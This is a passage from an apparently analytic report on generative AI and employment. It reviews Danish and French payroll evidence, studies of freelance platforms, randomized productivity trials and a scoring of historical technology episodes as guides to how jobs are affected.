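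Differences between countries probably matter less than one might expect. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American employers, and Danish workers took up chatbots about as fast, so job-protection laws are unlikely to explain the null result there. Weak economies do complicate the European evidence. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank attributes weak employment in the euro area to a cyclical slowdown, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concluded that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that too little time has passed, and too few firms have adopted AI, to determine the total effect.

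*Method* is the hardest difference to resolve. Suppose two insurance offices each used to hire ten new clerks a year. One buys letter-writing software and the other does not, and both now hire eight. Meanwhile, a plumbing firm still hires ten apprentices. Comparing clerks with plumbers gives a 20 percent shortfall in clerk hiring, while comparing the two offices gives no difference. Both calculations are correct, and together they show that something reduced clerk hiring whether or not an office used the software.

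Employers may be leaving vacancies open because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they have not yet bought any AI tools. Revelio Labs interprets its own data this way. If so, AI has already reduced young people's employment without doing their work. Remote work, a surplus of graduates and the general slowdown in hiring would produce the same pattern without AI. The Danish and French comparisons are good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms bought AI tools and then needed fewer junior workers, at least through 2024 in Denmark. They cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations, because all of these affect adopters and non-adopters alike.

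## Freelance markets

Payroll records suggest that employers have responded to AI mostly by hiring fewer young people, and that the effect took a year or more to become clear. Clients of online freelancers can respond within days, and work for freelance writers and translators shrank within months of ChatGPT's release. Some economists treat freelance platforms as an early sign of what will happen to ordinary jobs. The platforms seem to be a good guide to which tasks AI can take over, but they are a poorer guide to how many employees, and which ones, will lose work.

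### Why platforms react first

On platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, a client describes a task, lists the skills required and offers a fixed budget or an hourly rate. Freelancers bid, the client chooses one, and the contract ends when the work is finished. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, examined more than 3 million posts and found that clients expected about half of the projects to last three weeks or less.

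A client who decides to use AI instead of a freelancer can stop posting jobs without giving notice, paying severance or waiting for anyone to retire. "There is little friction in this marketplace," the researcher Xiang Hui explains in WashU Olin's *Study: AI tools cause a decline in freelance work and income* (2023). Budgets, asking prices and work histories are also visible on the platforms, so researchers can measure a change soon after it happens.

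Freelancers sell narrower pieces of work than employees do. Suppose the insurance office from the first section pays a freelancer to write its replies to customers. Software that writes the letters replaces everything that freelancer sold. The office's own clerks lose that task too, but they still read files and phone customers. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and two co-authors add that ordinary jobs include meetings, e-mail and managing other people, so early use of AI may not affect employment statistics.

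### Fewer jobs within months

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracks about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares writers, copyeditors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected fields, such as data entry and video editing. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the others. Designers and illustrators lost almost the same amount after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. The two declines began at different dates, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

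The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss. Economists use logarithms to express changes as percentages, but zero has no logarithm, and most freelancers start no new job in most months. Hui and colleagues therefore used a substitute that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not for zeros and ones. Their other estimates imply that writers got about 14 percent fewer jobs. The chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did get work got 4.7 percent fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86).

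Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected about 1.4 million job posts that clients made on a large, unnamed platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared writing, software and engineering with data entry, audio and video work, which has lower exposure scores. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the more exposed work had fallen by 21 percent relative to the rest. Posts for writing fell by 30 percent, software and web development by 21 percent and engineering by 10 percent. After the image generators appeared, posts for graphic design fell by 18 percent and for 3D modeling by 16 percent.

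Job posts fell most for the kinds of work that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which supports the view that clients were switching to it. But posts are an imperfect measure of jobs, since as few as a quarter of them led to a hire. The average number of posts also fell in every group, including data entry. Clients were cutting back in general, and some may have cut writing first for reasons unrelated to AI.

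Teutloff and colleagues used posts from January 2021 to September 2023, also from an unnamed platform. They divided the posts into 116 kinds of work and labeled each kind with help from the language model GPT-4o. They labeled 12 kinds substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with a chatbot could do the work about as well as a freelancer. They labeled 59 complementary, meaning that AI could at least halve an expert's time but a non-expert would still do the work badly. They labeled the other 45 largely unaffected.

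After ChatGPT's release, job posts for substitutable work fell by 24 percent relative to unaffected work. More than half of that gap came from a 17 percent rise in posts for unaffected work. The researchers estimated the absolute fall in substitutable work at 7 percent, though compounding the two changes gives about 11 percent (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). Almost all of this absolute fall came from projects of three weeks or less. Complementary work did not change significantly overall, but some kinds grew quickly.

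| Kind of work | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Real estate writing | −52% |
| Translation between Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog writing | −20% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| AI-powered chatbots | +179% |

Some of these kinds of work may have been growing or shrinking before ChatGPT, so the individual figures are less reliable than the average.

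### Programming and new kinds of projects

Studies disagree about how ChatGPT affected freelance programmers. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, found that web developers on one platform won 6.4 percent more jobs after ChatGPT's release than similar freelancers in construction design, a field that chatbots barely affected. Demirci and colleagues found 21 percent fewer posts for software and web work. Qiao and colleagues followed freelancers who were already active, so established developers may have gained jobs while the total number of posts shrank. The platforms and comparison groups may also differ. Teutloff and colleagues' finer categories suggest that there were both gains and losses, since posts fell for simple web programming and rose for machine learning.

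Programmers who remained appear to have gained modestly, according to Upwork's own figures. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that freelancers whose jobs were at least a quarter coding earned 11 percent more for the same jobs in 2025 than in November 2022, though general inflation may account for much of that.

In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), staff at OpenAI and Upwork, compared about 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with Upwork posts. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations but only 1.3 percent of posts in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing had fallen more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of substitution, in which work that people often do with ChatGPT made up a smaller share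 of posts over time and other work a larger one. The other 20 did not. For example, in the year to mid-2026, web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 2 percentage points while mobile app development's rose by 2.3.

Chin and colleagues also studied posts that ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed budgets for these posts were about 52 percent higher than for others in the same field and month, but hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher. Freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days. AI-related projects therefore seem to be larger but not to pay noticeably more per hour.

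These projects are an unusual example of reinstatement. They were more likely than others to combine tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, such as generating video with AI and adding motion graphics. In nearly 99 percent of these combinations, clients had often requested each task separately. Lists of job titles would probably miss new work of this kind. But Chin and colleagues did not follow individual freelancers, so their results do not show whether the writers who lost work got any of the new work. Clients with large budgets may also be more likely to ask for AI skills.

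### Whether experience still pays

Freelancers with more past jobs and higher past earnings generally lost at least as much as others, and often more, although Hui and colleagues had expected skilled freelancers to be safer. The Brookings essay presents this result as clear, but the journal article calls it "suggestive", and many of the estimates are not statistically significant. One possible reason is that AI improves weak writers' work more than strong writers' work, so clients see less need to pay for the best. Another is that the most successful freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices significantly.

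Teutloff and colleagues compared job posts by the experience level clients asked for. In substitutable work, posts fell by similar amounts for novices, intermediate freelancers and veterans. In complementary work, posts fell only for novices, by about 15 percent. This fits Autor and Thompson's account of automation, in which experience loses value when machines take over the expert part of a job but not when they take over the simple part.

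The longest record covers 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 Upwork freelancers completed between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, scored each freelancer's field with the strictest version of the Eloundou score, which counts only tasks that a chatbot can speed up without extra software. Translation scored highest, at 0.8, and audio production scored zero. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed fields fell 7.0 percent relative to unexposed fields. In the year to March 2026 the gap was 9.6 percent, so the early losses had persisted.

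Here too, the 7 percent figure understates the loss. Siddiq and Zhang added one to each freelancer's quarterly contract count so that they could take logarithms, and the figure measures the fall in that sum. For a freelancer who would have had one contract in a quarter, the sum falls from 2 to 1.86, so contracts fall from 1 to 0.86, or 14 percent.

The two researchers then built a model for each quarter that predicts a freelancer's number of contracts from their description of their skills, their education and work history, their reputation on the platform, and their hourly rate. They ran the model with every combination of these four factors and averaged how much adding each one changed the prediction, a measure called the Shapley value. In the most exposed fields, the three measures of skill and experience together came to predict 7.8 percent fewer contracts than before, relative to unexposed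 fields, while the hourly rate predicted 1.1 percent more.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that experience counts for less. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls in exposed fields, some of the contributions have to fall. Profiles also show what kind of work a person does, so if clients need fewer translators, the model may attribute the fall to the word "translation" in a profile, even if clients still prefer experienced translators to new ones.

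A second test avoids part of this problem by comparing freelancers with one another. Siddiq and Zhang split them into a stronger and a weaker half, based on how much their profiles had raised predicted demand before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead narrowed by 6 percent more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones, and by 10 percent more in the latest year. Demand also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. The overall shift of 3 percent was too small to distinguish from zero, but the shift in the latest year was 8 percent.

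To test how easily chance could produce these results, the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among 102 fields 2,000 times. For the latest year, the shuffled scores produced a change as large as the real one in the stronger half's lead 17 percent of the time, and in price 12 percent of the time. They produced both at once only 0.5 percent of the time. Price therefore probably matters somewhat more than it did, and a strong record somewhat less, but the size of the shift is uncertain. The profiles date from March 2026 and exclude freelancers who had closed their accounts by then, which may hide some of the heaviest losses.

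### Translators

Translators have competed with machines for longer than most other freelancers. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because Google Translate had already affected it. Hui and colleagues cite Yilmaz and others (2023), who found that Google's machine translation had, even before ChatGPT, reduced online translators' work by about 5 percent on average.

Qiao and colleagues measured that second shock from May 2022 to October 2023, again using freelancers in construction design for comparison. Translators' jobs fell by 9.0 percent, and the losses grew after March 2023, when OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. They also report a 29.7 percent fall in translators' earnings, but that figure is unreliable. About four in five of the monthly records show no work, and with so many zeros the estimate can depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether to count earnings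 in dollars or cents. Using the same method, they estimate that web developers' earnings rose by 66.5 percent from only 6.4 percent more jobs, which is hard to believe.

To explain why translators lost work and developers gained it, Qiao and colleagues propose a model with a turning point. While AI is a weak assistant, each improvement helps freelancers do more. Once it is good enough for clients to rely on, each further improvement reduces the need for freelancers. Across the fields they studied, some moved from gains to losses when GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT's first model, and none moved the other way. Similarly, the number of bank tellers held up through decades of cash machines, then fell once customers could bank on their phones. But the study covers only seven months after GPT-4's release, which is too short to show that no field ever recovers.

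Declines also depended on how well AI handled each language. Teutloff and colleagues found larger declines for Western European languages than for Arabic or Hebrew, in which language models were weaker.

Much of the change in translators' work doesn't show up in job counts. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a move from translating whole texts to "post-editing", or correcting fragments of machine output. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that some platforms impose poorly paid post-editing and that translators tend to dislike it. Suppose a translator used to earn $100 for a text that took four hours, and now earns $40 for correcting a machine draft in two. Each counts as one job, but hourly pay has dropped from $25 to $20, and the translator needs twice as many jobs to fill the day.

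The translation market also appears to be splitting. Cheap, simple work is under threat, while excellent translators and linguists who work with language technology are still in demand. Reports of people leaving the occupation are mostly anecdotal, but Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators were more likely than newer ones to stop working on the platform, perhaps because they had better alternatives.

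### Other explanations for the decline

Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, argues that clients who leave freelance platforms are replacing freelancers with AI, although leaving does not necessarily mean that. Its *AI's first substitution* reports that Upwork and Fiverr's share of Ramp customers' spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to AI providers rose from zero to nearly 3 percent. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped, and those that had spent the most switched fastest. They spent about 3 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work.

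These figures can't establish that AI caused the cuts. The decline is measured from a year before ChatGPT, when remote work was still unusually common. The share of spending on AI rose by almost six times as much as the share on freelancers fell, so most of the new AI spending must have paid for something other than replacing freelancers. The heaviest users of freelancers also had the most to cut. Some businesses may have hired their favorite freelancers directly or moved to another platform, and both would appear in Ramp's figures as lost freelance work. Teutloff and colleagues found that traffic to their platform stayed about level around ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against a sudden exodus then, but not in later years.

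AI-written applications are another possible cause. A client who receives fifty polished proposals may be unable to tell good freelancers from bad ones and may give up. Siddiq and Zhang summarize experiments in which AI made cover letters by experts and non-experts more alike, making it harder to choose between them. In a separate study of an online labor market, an AI writing tool led applicants to tailor their letters more closely, but tailoring then became a weaker predictor of a reply.

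An increase in applications does not explain the early losses, however. Teutloff and colleagues found about 22 percent more applicants per post in substitutable work, which they attribute to fewer posts rather than more applications. Demirci and colleagues also found more competition among freelancers as posts declined. Those data end in 2023, and AI-written applications may matter more now. AI-written applications could also help explain why freelancers' descriptions of themselves have become less useful for predicting who gets hired. They explain less well why education, work history and past clients' reviews have lost predictive value, since AI cannot easily fake those.

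### Early indicator or separate market

Timing is the strongest reason to treat freelance work as an early indicator. Demand for freelance writing had clearly fallen by mid-2023, but the gap in young people's employment in the ADP payroll data became statistically significant under the broadest adjustments only in 2024. Freelance platforms and exposure scores also both point to writing as one of the first kinds of work to be affected.

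Lost freelance work can also mean more work for employees. A marketing manager who used to commission blog posts may now write them with ChatGPT. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis in which 43.5 percent of the work messages linked to a particular occupation's tasks came from people in other occupations. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that AI makes junior employees productive enough for firms to stop hiring novice freelancers. If so, some of the decline on platforms reflects work moving into firms and does not predict job losses there.

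The workers differ as well. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8.5 million people worldwide had found work through online platforms by 2020, and that only about 2.3 million of them worked that way full-time. The Upwork freelancers in Hui and colleagues' sample earned an average of about $200 a month on the platform. Many people on these platforms live in lower-wage countries such as India, Pakistan and the Philippines. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), on freelancers in Bangladesh, describes a market with far more workers than jobs.

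The two markets differ most in how well experience protected workers. On the platforms, a strong track record gave writers and translators little or no protection, while in American payroll data experienced workers in exposed occupations have largely kept their jobs. A likely reason is that experienced employees know the firm, its customers and its unwritten rules, while freelancers mostly sell the finished text. Hui and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to ordinary jobs, which last longer, combine many tasks and give firms stronger reasons to hire skilled people.

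Employed copywriters and translators would provide the clearest test of whether declines in freelance work precede declines in the wider labor market. If they do, experienced employees in those occupations, as well as those in their early twenties, should begin to lose work within a few years of the freelancers.

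## Randomized trials of AI at work

Payroll and freelance records reflect everything that has changed since 2022, so economists disagree about how much of the change AI caused. Randomized trials largely avoid this problem by giving an AI tool to some workers chosen at random. The two groups start out alike, so a large difference afterwards is probably due to the tool. Trials have shown that AI speeds up many tasks, often most for weaker workers. They are much less useful for predicting effects on jobs, because nobody is hired or dismissed during a typical trial.

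### Chatbots and assistants, 2022 to 2024

The best-known experiments tested tools that are now several generations old. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT to professionals doing writing tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave GPT-4 to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types.

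*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied an AI assistant for customer support workers. The study was not randomized, although people often list it with the trials. The workers got the assistant at different times, so the study provides the same kind of evidence as cities that switched to dial telephones in different years.

| Study | Workers | Tool | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
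| Noy and Zhang | 453 college-educated professionals | ChatGPT | 40% less time, 18% higher quality |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | On suitable tasks, 25% faster and about 32% higher quality; on an unsuitable one, 19 points fewer correct answers |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | GitHub Copilot | 26% more completed tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points |
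| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (not randomized) | 5,172 customer support workers | Chat assistant | 15% more issues resolved per hour |

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang had marketers, grant writers, managers and others each write two short pieces, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them signed up for ChatGPT between the two. People experienced in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had been offered the chatbot. On the second piece, the ChatGPT group took about 17 minutes and the others 27. Weak writers gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while strong writers kept their grades and saved time. The correlation between the first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so a writer's own skill mattered much less when using the chatbot.

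Participants' own skill mattered less because most of them relied on ChatGPT instead. A third submitted its first answer unchanged, and those who edited it mostly made superficial changes that did not improve their grades. As a group, they scored no higher than ChatGPT's unedited output. The tasks suited ChatGPT because they required neither careful fact-checking nor knowledge of a particular company, and Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs.

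The consulting experiment shows how much the choice of task matters. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled such work well. The others advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received would lead them to the wrong brand unless they also read the interview notes closely. The right answer came from 84.5 percent of consultants without AI, 71 percent with GPT-4, and 60 percent with GPT-4 and a short course on using it. The consultants who used AI also scored higher for coherence, so their wrong advice was more persuasive. Because the researchers designed this task so that the AI of 2023 would fail, the result does not show how often AI misleads consultants in practice, and later models may well handle it.

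Cui and colleagues' estimate is imprecise because many developers ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders raised the share to 42.5 percent, but the company soon gave everyone access, which ended the comparison. The economists measured output by counting "pull requests", which are code changes submitted for review. The count can also rise if developers split the same work into smaller requests. According to MIT Sloan, output rose by 27 to 39 percent for junior developers and recent hires, and by 8 to 13 percent for senior ones.

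Customer support showed a similar pattern. The working paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) reported a 34 percent productivity gain from an AI assistant for novices and less skilled workers. The published version (2025) found that the most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, attributes the novices' gains to the assistant passing on the methods of successful support workers, whose conversations it was trained on.

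### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, the research organization METR ran a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists whom the researchers consulted had predicted a 39 percent cut.

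The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. They reported that the AI did not use their unwritten knowledge of the projects.

That result describes the tools of early 2025, and it probably no longer holds. In August 2025, as coding agents were spreading, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). For ten developers from the first trial, AI cut task time by 18 percent, though the data were consistent with anything from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4 percent, and the range again included zero.

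METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the tools had become useful enough to distort the results. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part. Timing the work also became difficult, since a developer can do something else while an agent works.

METR has since tried other methods. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff members and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but the author treats these figures as rough upper limits.

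METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People use AI partly for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do, such as making an attractive dashboard for a small set of data. Epoch AI makes the same point about engineers who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They would not have written some of the code without AI, so the hours it would have taken them overstate the gain. Even the lower figures may be too high, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in the first trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

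### Agents that do the work

In the early trials, a person did the task with AI's help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse arrangement in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Their study covered 647 customer service workers on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, in August 2024. For 302 of them, an AI agent answered standard inquiries while the worker supervised and took over when necessary. These inquiries made up less than a tenth of all chats, and the workers handled the rest themselves.

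The average chat became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But ratings fell substantially for the kind of inquiry the agent handled. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent had met a technical problem. They did worse when the agent handed over a customer who was already angry, partly because they put in less effort. They also gave more attention to their other chats. Overall, service became faster and its quality hardly changed. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

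Agents can also advise specialists. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested one that helps administrators manage the rules for logging in to an organization's systems. Administrators who used it worked faster, and their accuracy was 48 percent higher on average. Accuracy more than tripled on finding gaps in the rules but rose less on merging rules that overlapped. Because the agent was built for this work and tested on selected tasks, these gains are likely larger than an ordinary office would see.

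### From time saved to jobs

To forecast jobs from a trial result, an economist first has to convert time saved on a task into output per worker. Noy and Zhang's participants finished their writing in 40 percent less time, which means about 67 percent more writing per hour. If such writing takes up a quarter of the working week, the saving is 10 percent of the week, and output rises by about 11 percent (1 ÷ 0.9).

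The gain also depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. METR (2026) gives a formula for a researcher who divides the week between coding and everything else:

U = [β × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here U is the factor by which the researcher's output rises, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, s is the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose coding takes half the week and AI triples its speed. Output rises 1.5-fold if extra code is useless without more of everything else (σ = 0), and doubles if code substitutes fairly easily for other work (σ = 2). METR does not know which value of σ is right for AI research.

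The step from output to employment depends on customers. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor of (1 + g) and prices fall in step, to 1 ÷ (1 + g) of their old level. If demand elasticity is e, customers buy (1 + g)^e times as much. Dividing this by the new output per worker gives the change in the number of workers needed:

(1 + g)^e ÷ (1 + g) = (1 + g)^(e − 1)

For the 15 percent gain in customer support, g is 0.15.

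| Demand elasticity (e) | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +7% | −7% |
| 1 | +15% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +23% | +7% |

The same trial result is therefore compatible with employment falling, staying the same or rising. A more powerful tool would make the change larger without determining its direction. If output per worker doubled, employment would fall by 29 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 41 percent at 1.5. Noy and Zhang similarly think demand for programming could grow enormously if programming became cheaper, but they are less sure about advertising.

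The formula assumes that wages are the only cost, that pay stays the same, that employers pass on the whole saving to customers, and that nothing else affects demand. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the answer can change. If wages are half of costs, a 15 percent gain lowers the price by only 6.5 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 4 percent instead of rising by 7 percent, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.1 to prevent any loss. Employment is also lower if employers keep part of the saving as profit, as large firms seem to have done when electricity made factories more productive.

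Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to prices. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's statement ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. AI did become good at reading scans, but the United States now has a shortage of radiologists, partly because its population is aging. Radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent they are and sign the report, so reading scans faster speeds up only part of the job.

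### Why novices gain in trials but lose jobs

In the ADP payroll records, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen 19 percent behind its growth elsewhere, even though the trials seem to imply that firms should want more beginners. In a hypothetical support office, a novice earns $15 an hour and resolves two issues in that time, while an experienced worker earns $22 and resolves three. Each issue costs $7.50 with the novice and $7.33 with the experienced worker. If AI makes the novice 34 percent more productive and doesn't help the experienced worker, the novice's cost per issue drops to $5.60.

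Part of the contradiction comes from confusing weak workers with new ones. Noy and Zhang's participants averaged about ten years in their occupations, and even the weaker half of the consultants worked at a very selective firm. The customer support and Copilot studies provide better evidence about newcomers, who gained most in both.

Weaker workers also do not always gain from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small business owners in Kenya, in which AI advice helped strong performers and tended to hurt weak ones. In a trial reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people studied a technical subject with or without AI. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained, but their skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers did. *Verified, not generated* suggests that AI narrows gaps when it supplies reliable expertise and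 widens them when users have to judge its advice. Beginners may therefore gain less in jobs that require more judgment than customer support does.

These qualifications make the puzzle smaller, but they do not explain why firms would hire fewer beginners.

One possible reason is that AI is better at codified knowledge, which people have written down, than at tacit knowledge, which they pick up by experience. METR's first trial fits this explanation, since AI helped least where the developers knew the most. Noy and Zhang's follow-up survey fits too, since most of the people who did not find ChatGPT useful at work said it lacked knowledge specific to their job. Customer support fits less well, because the assistant apparently spread the best workers' unwritten methods to everyone else, which it could do because the company had a record of their conversations. If employers record more of what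 experienced workers do, tacit knowledge may not protect those workers for long.

AI could also make workers interchangeable, which may be one reason freelance clients seem to give less weight to experience. In Noy and Zhang's trial, weak and strong writers with ChatGPT submitted much the same text. Under Autor and Thompson's account of expertise, this interchangeability should lower pay and open the occupation to more people. The payroll records do not fit that prediction, because base pay has hardly changed and newcomers have lost ground.

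Employers, unlike freelance clients, already have experienced staff. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, of whom ten leave each year. If AI raises output per worker by 15 percent and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the firm needs only 93 people. If it dismisses nobody, it will hire three people that year instead of ten. A 7 percent reduction in staff then becomes a 70 percent reduction in hiring, which falls mostly on the young, even if AI would have helped them most. The working paper on customer support also found that the assistant made workers less likely to leave, which would reduce vacancies further. Hiring falls this way only when demand responds weakly to price. At an elasticity above one, the same firm would hire more people than before.

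Firms may also need fewer trainees. Beginners usually do simple work that offsets the cost of training them, so if AI does that work, hiring them becomes more expensive. Noy and Zhang ask whether advertising will need one senior manager directing ChatGPT or ten juniors editing its output. Agents make it easier to rely on the one manager. In the Taobao trial, the agent took over standard inquiries, the kind of work an office might give to a newcomer.

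If AI helps people learn faster, a firm also needs fewer trainees at any one time. An office that takes on two trainees a year has two in training if the training lasts a year, but one on average if it lasts six months. Faster training would lower the number of young workers without lowering the number hired each year. In the ADP data, hiring has also slowed in occupations exposed to AI, so faster learning cannot fully explain the drop in young workers. AI may also make training less effective. *Verified, not generated* cites an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 learned less because they could get answers without working through the problems.

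Both the trainee explanation and the example of the firm with 100 workers imply that firms using AI should have cut junior hiring more than other firms, which the Danish records through 2024 do not show. Still, the example explains more of the payroll pattern than the other accounts because it involves no change to existing workers' jobs or pay. A direct test would randomly assign AI tools to some firms and track whom each firm hired. The trials described here gave the tools to individual workers, teams or tasks, and none of them measured hiring.

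## Scoring each episode against the data

The first four years of generative AI most resemble the introduction of robots in German factories and dial telephones in American cities. In both cases, newcomers lost access to jobs while total employment held up. The histories of farm machinery, electric power and computers also predicted a slow start, but they either give little indication of who would lose work or point to the wrong people. This ranking depends on American data, and Danish data produce a different one.

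### The table

A cell is "matched" if a forecaster who relied on that episode would have been right about AI since 2022, "missed" if wrong, and "half" if right about part of the answer. "Too early" means that the AI data are not yet sufficient to answer the question, and "no record" means that the historical sources do not cover it. Each "matched" cell counts as one point, and each "half" cell counts as half a point. The robots column uses German data because the main American study compared places and did not follow workers.

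| Question | AI since 2022 | Farm machinery | Electric power | Switchboards | Robots (Germany) | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed of change in the job mix | Slow | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| 2. Total employment | No visible fall | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched | Matched |
| 3. Hiring or dismissals | Mostly less hiring | No record | No record | Half | Matched | No record |
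| 4. Age groups | Young people lose entry; experienced employees stay | Missed | No record | Half | Matched | No record |
| 5. Skill and pay | Clerical and customer service jobs shrink; well-paid desk jobs are also exposed | Missed | Half | Half | Missed | Half |
| 6. Jobs or wages | Jobs | Half | Missed | Matched | Matched | No record |
| 7. New work | New tasks in old jobs; some new firms | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
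| **Points** | | **2.5** | **2.5** | **4.5** | **5** | **2.5** |

### Slow change fits every episode

All five episodes predicted that the mix of jobs would change slowly and that total employment would not fall, and recent data match both predictions. Dominski and colleagues used the American household survey to compare employment by occupation in the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. Occupations whose exposure to AI rose more did not lose employment relative to the others. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) followed all private-sector employees in Norway and found that, between October 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.3 percent in the least exposed fifth.

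People who say that AI resembles earlier technologies most often cite steady total employment, but that evidence can't show which technology AI resembles, because a forecaster who had read only about tractors would have predicted it as well as one who had read only about switchboards.

### Newcomers and experienced workers

The episodes differ most on the questions about hiring and age. In Germany, people who entered the labor market after robots arrived accounted for just over half of the loss of factory jobs, and most existing workers kept theirs. American payroll records since 2022 show a similar pattern, and the household survey now supports them. Dominski and colleagues found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. A standard deviation is roughly the gap in exposure between the average office job and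 the average computer job. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that fewer young people entered them. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

The cause may still differ. German employers find dismissals costly, which may explain why existing workers were safe. American employers can dismiss people cheaply and have mostly kept their experienced staff anyway. Norway should show the German pattern most clearly, because it has strong employment protection and uses AI heavily. Yet Hernæs and Kostøl found no clear gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations, although they found a decline in some jobs, such as software development. Their estimate is imprecise and covers everyone aged 21 to 30, which could hide a loss among the youngest. They also cite a Swedish study that found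 a 5.5 percent decline among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and a Finnish study that found little decline.

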